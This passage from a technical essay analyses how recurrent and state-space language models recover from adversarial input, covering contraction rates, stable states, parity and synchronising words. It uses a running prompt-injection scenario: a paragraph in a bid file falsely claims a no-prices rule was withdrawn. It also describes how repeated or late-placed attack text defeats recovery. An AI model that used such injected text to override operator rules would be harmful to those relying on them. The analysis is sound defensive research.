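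| Task (measure) | Tanh, free | Tanh, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, Wikitext-2 (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character, Penn Treebank (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Next chord, Bach chorales (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in travel queries (F1 score) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |

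Lower numbers are better in every row except the last. A perplexity of N means the model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among N equally likely words.

Enforcing stability barely hurt the tanh networks' performance. The LSTM lost about a third of its lead over the unconstrained tanh network on words and all of its lead on characters. Its character-level loss rose from 1.4 to 1.9 bits, which means the typical probability it gave the correct character fell by about 30 percent.

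The constraints kept the LSTM's forget gate below 0.64, so less than 1 percent of a stored value remained in its cell after 11 characters, or about two English words. Miller and Hardt expect that weaker conditions could narrow the gap between stable and unconstrained networks. Different settings for the stable networks might also have helped.

In return, these constraints give a recovery time, which Miller and Hardt didn't compute. The following calculation is original. It puts their limits into the same kind of two-by-two matrix that Terzi and colleagues used for δISS, with differences measured by their largest entry. With a forget ceiling of 0.64, the cell state can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78, and the differences between two runs obey

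new cell difference ≤ 0.64 × (cell difference) + 0.27 × (hidden difference)

new hidden difference ≤ 0.64 × (cell difference) + 0.36 × (hidden difference)

Because the spectral radius is 0.94, the difference between the attacked and unattacked states shrinks a thousandfold within about 110 tokens and a millionfold within about 220, after any attack and on any later text. Enforcing this guarantee raised the word model's perplexity by 18 percent.

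Enforcing stability may hurt performance more than these results suggest, because the experiment was a weak test of long memory. During training, the gradients reached back only 35 words or 150 characters, so even the unconstrained LSTM had little chance to learn to store anything for longer.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of lost memory. *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models* (2026) proves that a model's average loss can stay constant on an endless text even if the model remembers only the last W tokens. The proof uses a text in which each token depends only on the W tokens before it, so a model with a window of W tokens predicts it as well as possible. If the model is then tested on a random symbol that appeared just before the window, it can do no better than chance.

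On real text, the loss of memory would raise perplexity only slightly. If one token in 10,000 depends on something much earlier in the text, and losing the memory lowers that token's probability from 0.99 to 0.01, the model gets nearly all of these tokens wrong, but its perplexity rises by less than 0.05 percent.

### Unstable models on ordinary text

Miller and Hardt doubt that the gap in their language results reflects a need for instability. They fed the free LSTMs sequences from the data and searched for the pair of states whose difference grew most. Over about 80 characters or 100 words, even the worst pair they found moved closer together. The free models also improved little when given more than a moderate amount of context. Miller and Hardt argue that if a stable and an unstable model perform equally well, either the task doesn't need long-term memory or the unstable model doesn't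 have it.

Instability helped when Miller and Hardt trained networks on short excerpts of music. The best networks could amplify a difference by a factor of about 3.5 in one step, and they predicted new music better than stable ones. With longer excerpts, the factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared.

The result on ordinary text is encouraging for an LSTM that has to recover from an attack, because both runs process ordinary text after the attack, but it doesn't guarantee recovery. The reported worst case is the worst found in a search from 20 random pairs of states with small entries, so the true worst case may be worse. An attacker can use token sequences that never occur in the data to drive the state far from those starting points. Ordinary text may not bring the runs back together from there, just as a steady input of 1 never reunites the two runs of the one-number tanh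 model after a single −1.

The measurement also doesn't apply to the attack span itself, where the attacker can look for tokens that make the difference grow.

### How accuracy pushes the rate towards 1

Several theorems concern the kinds of memory a stable network can imitate. *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) shows that how well a linear network approximates a target depends closely on how fast the target's memory fades. *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) defines a similar notion of fading memory for nonlinear networks. Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, derives a direct relation between a model's error and its contraction rate.

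In Song's setting, the network receives an independent random number at each step. It must output a weighted sum of all the numbers so far, in which the jth most recent has weight c/j^α, with α greater than 1. These weights shrink slowly as j grows. With α = 1.5, the hundredth most recent number still has a thousandth of the weight of the latest.

A contracting network can respond to the jth most recent number with a strength of at most MKλ^(j−1), where K limits how much an input can move the state and M how much the state can move the output. This exponential eventually falls far below c/j^α. Beyond that point the network contributes almost nothing, and everything the target still owes to older numbers becomes error. With δ = ln(1/λ), the mean squared error for small δ is at least

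C [δ / ln(e/δ)]^(2α−1)

for some constant C. If α is 1.5, the exponent is 2. Leaving the logarithm aside, reducing this minimum error a hundredfold then requires a δ ten times smaller. The recovery limit is proportional to 1/δ, so it becomes ten times as long.

A larger state can't lower this minimum. Song also tested this in experiments. At a fixed contraction limit, the widest diagonal state-space model left 0.0007 percent of the variation unexplained for a target that faded exponentially at that limit. It left 1.1 percent for the slowly fading weights above, and 4.5 percent for a target that faded exponentially but more slowly than the model. Widening the model barely changed the last figure. The error depended on how much of the target's memory outlasted the model's.

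Moving the rate closer to 1 steadily improved the diagonal model, but a gated network eventually stopped improving. So a slow rate is necessary for long memory but doesn't guarantee it. The experiments used artificial data and only 64 steps of context. Song also notes that selective models can fall outside the theorem because they need not have a uniform rate.

### Fixed decay in larger language models

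Much larger models give a better idea of how much performance a stable model loses on ordinary text. *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (Qin, Shen and Zhong, 2025) compares trained language models that differ mainly in how their recurrent layers forget. Each layer keeps a table like the one in the Kimi and Qwen models and multiplies it by a decay factor at every token. One design, TNL, fixes these factors below 1 before training, so each recurrent layer contracts at the same rate on every text. The other designs either compute the factors from the current token, as Mamba does, or learn factors that are the same for every token.

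The table shows results for models with about 1.45 billion parameters, trained on roughly 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is an average over eight tests of reading, common sense and science.

| How the layer forgets | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed factors (TNL) | 2.552 | 50.4% |
| Trained factors, the same for every token | 2.545 | 49.6% |
| Factors from the current token, one per table (as in Mamba-2) | 2.529 | 50.3% |
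| Factors from the current token, one per feature | 2.513 | 50.9% |
| Factors from the tokens so far, nearly all close to 1 (LightNet) | 2.561 | 49.4% |
| No recurrent layers (LLaMA, a Transformer) | 2.520 | 50.4% |

Fixed factors raised perplexity by about 2 percent compared with the Mamba-2 design and by about 4 percent compared with the best design. Accuracy differed by half a percentage point or less. These losses are much smaller than those in Miller and Hardt's LSTMs, whose constraints also limited how strongly the state could influence the gates. A TNL layer's factors don't depend on the state, so there is no such influence to restrict.

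Too little forgetting also hurt performance. LightNet, which hardly forgets, had a higher loss than TNL. In a separate test on a family of layers that includes the delta-rule designs, removing the decay raised perplexity by about 9 percent. Qin and colleagues found that the range of the decay factors mattered more than whether they depended on the input, and that the best models had median factors around 0.8. A constant factor of 0.8 would shrink a difference a thousandfold in 31 tokens.

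A median doesn't give a recovery time, though, because the slowest table in the slowest layer determines how long the last traces of an attack remain. These slow tables are also the most likely to hold long memories. The models read at most 2,048 tokens at a time during training, and common-sense tests rarely depend on a sentence thousands of tokens back. The small differences in loss and accuracy therefore don't show that fixed decay would do little harm on the file of bids, where the model has to retain the rule on page 3 for 297 pages.

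### Networks that contract by design

A designer can choose a form of network that is contracting for any values of its free parameters, so the weights don't need correcting after each training step. In recurrent equilibrium networks, for example, a formula turns the free parameters into weights that satisfy a contraction condition, and each update solves an equation for the values of the hidden units. Control engineers have used these networks mainly to model machines and design controllers, so their results provide little evidence about language.

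Kozachkov and colleagues built their networks from small contracting parts. In their most successful design, they generated 16 sparse random networks of 32 units each, checked that each one contracts, and kept their internal weights fixed. Training adjusted only the input and output layers and the connections between the parts, with those connections constrained to preserve contraction. The combined network received images one pixel at a time and classified them. It was tested on handwritten digits with the pixels in a scrambled order and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

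| Network | Parameters | Scrambled digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting parts | 130,000 | 96.94% | 65.72% |
| Lipschitz RNN, also with a stability guarantee | 134,000 | 96.3% | 64.2% |
| LSTM | 68,000 | 92.7% | 59.7% |
| Transformer | 500,000 | 97.9% | 62.2% |
| S4, a state-space model | 7,900,000 | 98.7% | 91.13% |

These are each network's best results. The contracting network averaged 64.72 percent over ten runs on photographs. It did better than the LSTM on both tests, which shows that a contracting network can carry useful information across the 784 pixels of a digit. S4 scored much higher on photographs, but it has about 60 times as many parameters, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the stability constraint.

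Contraction even helped training. When Kozachkov and colleagues removed the constraint on the connections, accuracy on scrambled digits fell from 96.7 to 47.0 percent. Accuracy also depended on how they enforced contraction inside the parts. A version that trained all the weights under a different contraction condition levelled off at about 95 percent on digits and never reached 55 percent on photographs in early tests.

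A fading memory hurts performance less on these tasks than on parity. The network can still recognise a digit after losing some of its early pixels, and it has only ten labels to choose from. In parity, losing a single bit makes the answer wrong half the time.

A model loses even less from contraction when the input stays available. In *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to trace a curved line through a cluttered image. The best network scored 0.98 out of 1 for overlap with the correct line, but only if it stopped after the six steps used in training. By step 40, its answer had badly degraded. Linsley and colleagues then added a training penalty that encourages contraction near the network's final state. The score stayed at 0.98, and the answer was still correct at step 40.

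The penalty encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it, so it proves nothing about how the network responds to an attack. The network also receives the whole image again at every step, so it can forget its earlier states without losing track of the line. A recurrent language model reads page 3 only once, so the program would have to repeat the rule at intervals shorter than the model's memory to give it the same advantage.

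## Can a model keep long memories and still correct errors?

All states of a contracting model converge, so any difference between them eventually disappears, whether it came from ordinary or adversarial input. A model can avoid this by having several stable states and contracting only near each one. Small errors then fade, but a memory stored as the choice of stable state can last indefinitely.

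### A unit that stores one bit

The simplest example is a single number with the update

h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + u_t)

where u_t is the push from the current token. With no push, it behaves like the earlier one-number tanh model under a steady input of 1, resting near +0.957 or −0.957 and shrinking small errors about sixfold per token. In the file of bids, the positive value could mean that the rule against printing prices is in force. Zero is a resting point too, but an unstable one, because errors there double.

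Suppose the unit is at +0.957 and one attack token pushes it by −p. The new state is tanh(1.915 − p), which is positive if p is below about 1.915. After a push of 1, the state is 0.72, and it comes within 0.01 of the clean run three tokens later. After a push of 1.9, the state is only 0.015 and takes nine tokens to get that close. A push larger than 1.915 flips the unit, which then settles at −0.957 and stays there. Even among pushes that don't flip the unit, recovery can take arbitrarily long, because each halving of the gap between p and 1.915 adds about one token.

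Weak pushes can succeed by repetition. A steady push of −0.5 moves the state to about 0.80 and no further, however long it lasts. A steady push of −0.6 flips the unit in 12 tokens, although the unit would repair a single push three times as strong. The limit is

√2 − artanh(1/√2) ≈ 0.533

Beyond this value, the positive resting point no longer exists.

If no token pushes the state down by more than 0.5, a state above 0.80 stays above 0.80. When two runs are both above 0.80, each token they both read multiplies the difference between them by at most 0.71. The difference therefore shrinks a thousandfold within 21 tokens, while the model keeps the stored bit indefinitely. This doesn't contradict the limit on memory in contracting models, because the guarantee covers only attacks whose tokens push the state down by no more than 0.5.

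A designer could use this difference to protect marked instructions, which contraction can't do. If only a trusted marker token could push the unit by more than 0.5, the rule would survive any attack. In a full network, however, the attacker's text can also change the push on the unit through other units and lower layers, so the limit would have to hold for every state the text could produce.

### Why such memories are hard to train

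Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied this unit with an adjustable weight w in place of the 2. For any w above 1, the unit has two stable resting values, and a larger w lets it withstand stronger steady pushes. The table gives values calculated from the formulas for three weights.

| Weight w | Resting values | Error left after one token | Steady push it withstands | Single push it repairs | Error left after 20 tokens |
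|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.710 | 62% | 0.08 | 0.89 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | ±0.957 | 17% | 0.53 | 1.91 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 3% | 1.30 | 2.98 | 5 × 10⁻³¹ |

The last column also shows why training is difficult. Gradient-based training depends on how much a small change to an early state would affect a later output. If the unit removes small changes, the effect is almost zero, so training gets hardly any signal about what the unit should have stored. Bengio and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a network holds information securely near a stable resting point. Outside the region where the update contracts, gradients can stay large enough to learn from, but small disturbances grow and may push the state to the wrong value. *Credit Assignment through Time*, by Bengio and Frasconi, describes the same dilemma.

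In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained the unit's weight and its first three inputs. The remaining inputs, up to step 20, were random noise. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small, and it succeeded even less often on longer sequences. Simulated annealing, a random search that doesn't use gradients, solved all their test problems but took at least ten times as long as the other methods.

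The difficulty isn't absolute. Bengio and colleagues note that a network quickly finds good weights if it trains on short sequences first.

### What selective state-space models can track

Mamba can't form several stable resting values in the same way, because an entry with a multiplier below 1 has only one resting value for a repeated token. To store a bit, the layer has to keep the multiplier close to 1 and avoid writing to the entry.

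In principle, switching between keeping a stored value and replacing it is enough for many tasks. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, describe a task called Flip Flop, in which the instructions "write", "read" and "ignore" are each followed by a bit. After "read", the model has to give the bit that followed the latest "write". Two layers can do this for texts of any length. The first remembers the latest instruction. The second uses a multiplier of 0 to replace its stored bit after a "write", and a multiplier of 1 to keep it otherwise. A real Mamba layer can reach exactly 0 or 1 only through rounding.

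No contracting model can compute parity for strings of unlimited length, and neither can a model whose multipliers are never negative. On a long string of 1s, each entry of the second kind of model's state settles or keeps growing in one direction, while the correct answer alternates. Sarrof and colleagues prove that, at finite precision, models with no negative multipliers can handle exactly the finite-state tasks that don't require counting in cycles.

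Negative multipliers remove the obstacle to parity. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) replaced each Mamba multiplier s with 2s − 1, which extends the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. They trained the model on strings of up to 40 bits and tested it on strings of up to 256 bits. Its parity score rose from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The change did little harm to ordinary language modelling. In a 370-million-parameter model, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 24.84 to 25.02.

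Grazzi and colleagues prove that a layer can count modulo three only if its matrices, or products of them, can rotate the state; changing the state's sign is not enough. If each layer can apply several delta-rule updates per token, a stack of these layers can carry out any task that needs only finitely many states, although the construction may need up to 2ⁿ layers for n states.

These results concern what a model can represent when its state is accurate. Errors persist in Grazzi and colleagues' solution to parity, as they do in any solution that only flips a sign.

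### Why an affine update can't repair its stored values

Chung and colleagues prove that every affine recurrence has this weakness once it stores its values exactly. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are the states that represent "even" and "odd". The string 11 changes the parity twice, so it has to return each of them to itself. In an affine model, the combined effect of the two tokens has the form F(h) = Ah + b. Subtracting F(c₂) = c₂ from F(c₁) = c₁ gives

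A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂

The matrix A therefore leaves the direction from one stored value to the other unchanged. If an error δ moves the state along that line,

F(c₁ + δ) = c₁ + δ

so the error comes back at full size. Errors in other directions can shrink, but this is the direction in which an error can turn one answer into another. The proof extends to models that represent each value by several states, provided that the averages of those states differ.

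The proof fails for a nonlinear update because the slope can vary with the state. The tanh model h_t = tanh(2x_t h_{t−1}), whose state is a single number, computes parity if x_t is −1 for each 1 in the string and +1 for each 0. Its state switches between +0.957 and −0.957 at each 1. An error of 0.1 towards zero shrinks to about 0.02 after one token and 0.0035 after two, yet the model retains the parity indefinitely.

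A trained affine model stores its values only approximately, so each return to a stored value can add a little error. Nothing removes these errors, and if they tend to point the same way, they add up. For example, if the stored values are 1 apart and each return adds an error of 0.001 towards the wrong one, the state is halfway to the wrong value after 500 returns.

### How long trained models kept track

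Chung and colleagues tested this on three tasks. The first was parity, which they label C₂. The second, C₆, requires the model to keep a running total that returns to 0 after 5. The third, S₃, requires it to track the order of three objects as each token rearranges them, so the order of the tokens matters as well as their number.

Training began with strings of two tokens and doubled the length whenever the model did well, up to 60. Bengio and colleagues' remark about short sequences suggests this sort of schedule. The tests used strings of up to 1,000 tokens. The table gives the greatest length at which accuracy was at least 90 percent, first for one layer and then for two. A dash means the model never learned the task at length 60.

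| Model | Parity | C₆ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| KDA | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct (several delta-rule updates per token) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
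| Token-gated network (affine, gates from the token only) | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated network (gates also from the state) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The first seven models are affine, and the last two aren't. The Qwen and Kimi models use Gated DeltaNet and KDA, respectively, and the versions here allow negative multipliers.

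The perfect parity scores don't mean that the affine models correct errors. With only two stored values, an error does no harm until it reaches half the distance between them. A model that spaces its values evenly around a circle can tolerate an error of up to 90 degrees for parity but only 30 for C₆.

The table shows the best of 81 training runs for each model, task and depth, which makes the less reliable models look better than they are. With their best settings, the tanh and state-gated networks reached 1,000 from all three random starting points on every task. The two-layer token-gated network also reached 1,000 on S₃, but averaged 467.

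To test the explanation, Chung and colleagues compared the spread of states representing the same value with the smallest distance between different values. Among the affine models that could do S₃ at length 60 or more, when the spread passed half that distance was a good predictor of when accuracy would fail (correlation 0.87 on logarithmic scales). Failure typically came somewhat later, when the spread roughly equaled the distance.

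Networks that replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, or with a maximum or minimum also reached 1,000 on S₃. A network that rescaled its whole state after each update did not, because rescaling treats almost all directions alike.

Nonlinear updates slow training on long texts because each one normally can't be computed until the previous one is finished, while the effects of many affine updates can be combined in parallel. Chung and colleagues suggest mixing affine layers with nonlinear ones or with attention.

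### Random noise and adversarial text

Chung and colleagues ran their noise-injection test on S₃, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 at step 20. In the tanh network, the difference between the noisy and clean runs fell to about 5 millionths of its original size, probably as low as rounding allows. In the state-gated network, it fell to about 40 millionths. In Gated DeltaProduct, it never fell below 44 percent of its original size.

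Mamba's difference fell to 26 percent by step 60, but this wasn't useful correction, because its multipliers also shrink the distances between stored values and this model had failed to learn the task. In the token-gated network, the difference grew by a factor of 4 × 10¹¹ by step 500, but the distances between stored values had grown too, and the network was still at least 90 percent accurate at that length. The size of an error therefore means little unless we compare it with those distances.

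Adversarial text differs from random noise in the state. The noise was small and had no particular direction, while an attacker chooses tokens for their effect. Those tokens are also valid inputs, which the model has learned to act on. For example, one extra 1 in the attack span correctly moves a parity network from one stable value to the other.

If the attack span changes the parity, the clean and attacked runs differ forever, so the recovery time is infinite. The tanh network removes noise almost perfectly, but it cannot correct this difference because each run's answer is correct for its own input.

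The same problem arises with the file of bids. Suppose the model tracks whether the rule against printing prices is in force, and Halden's paragraph contains the false claim that the organiser has withdrawn it. If the model treats the claim as true, its state moves to the stable value for "withdrawn". Error correction then protects that false value as firmly as it protected the true one.

### When later text can restore a known state

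Automata theory, the study of machines with a finite number of states, gives a precise test for whether later text can undo such a change. A reset word, or synchronising word, is a string of inputs that takes the machine to one particular state whatever state it started in. *Subset Synchronization and Careful Synchronization of Binary Finite Automata* (2014) lists the design of noise-resistant systems among the classical applications of synchronising words.

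In Flip Flop, "write 1" is a reset word. Even an affine layer can carry it out by multiplying the stored bit by 0, which removes the bit and any error in it. This is consistent with Chung and colleagues' theorem, which applies only to strings that preserve all the stored values. "Ignore" is such a string, so an error that enters between two writes persists until the second.

Parity has no reset word. Both 0 and 1 take different states to different states, so "even" and "odd" can never merge. The same is true of C₆ and S₃, where every token can be undone. In all three of Chung and colleagues' tasks, once an attack has changed the model's value, feeding the same text to the attacked and unattacked runs can't bring them back to the same value as long as the model tracks the state correctly.

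Other machines have reset words that ordinary text may rarely contain. Consider a dial with positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The letter b turns it one position forward, from 3 back to 0. The letter a moves it from 0 to 1 and does nothing at the other positions. The string abbbabbba always leaves the dial at 1:

| Input so far | Possible positions |
|---|---|
| none | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| a | 1, 2, 3 |
| abbb | 0, 1, 2 |
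| abbba | 1, 2 |
| abbbabbb | 0, 1 |
| abbbabbba | 1 |

No shorter string works. The dial belongs to a series of machines that Jan Černý introduced. *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (2025) explains that he proved the shortest reset word for the machine with n states has (n − 1)² letters, which is 9 for the dial and 9,801 for 100 states. Černý's conjecture is that no n-state machine with a reset word needs a longer one. *Synchronizing Automata* (2026), a survey from August, treats this as an open problem, and *G⁺ Method and Černý Conjecture* (2026), from November, still calls it a conjecture.

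Checking whether a reset word exists at all is much easier. A machine has one exactly when, for every pair of states, some string takes both to the same state. The clean and attacked runs are in one such pair of states, so we can use this test to check whether, after any attack, some later text could bring them to the same state. The text that actually follows may not do so. For example, if every later letter is b, two dials at different positions never reach the same position.

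A network with several stable values would recover in two stages. First, a reset word in the shared text would bring both runs near the same stable value. Local contraction would then remove the remaining difference. In the unit with w = 2, a push of +3 makes the state positive from any starting point between −1 and 1. With no further pushes, any two runs are within 0.01 of each other two tokens later. The recovery time then depends mainly on how soon the push occurs in the text.

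To apply this analysis to a language model, we would first have to know which values its state stores and how each token changes them. Training doesn't provide this information, so the analysis is practical only for parts of the state whose role we understand.

A reset also erases the old value. "Write 1" restores the right value only if that value is 1, so the text has to supply the lost information again unless the program has saved an earlier state. Repeating the rule on page 290 could reset just the part of the state that stores the rule, without changing the bidders' prices. But the attacker can use reset words too, and the last one takes effect, so the repetition wouldn't help if Halden's paragraph came later, on page 295.
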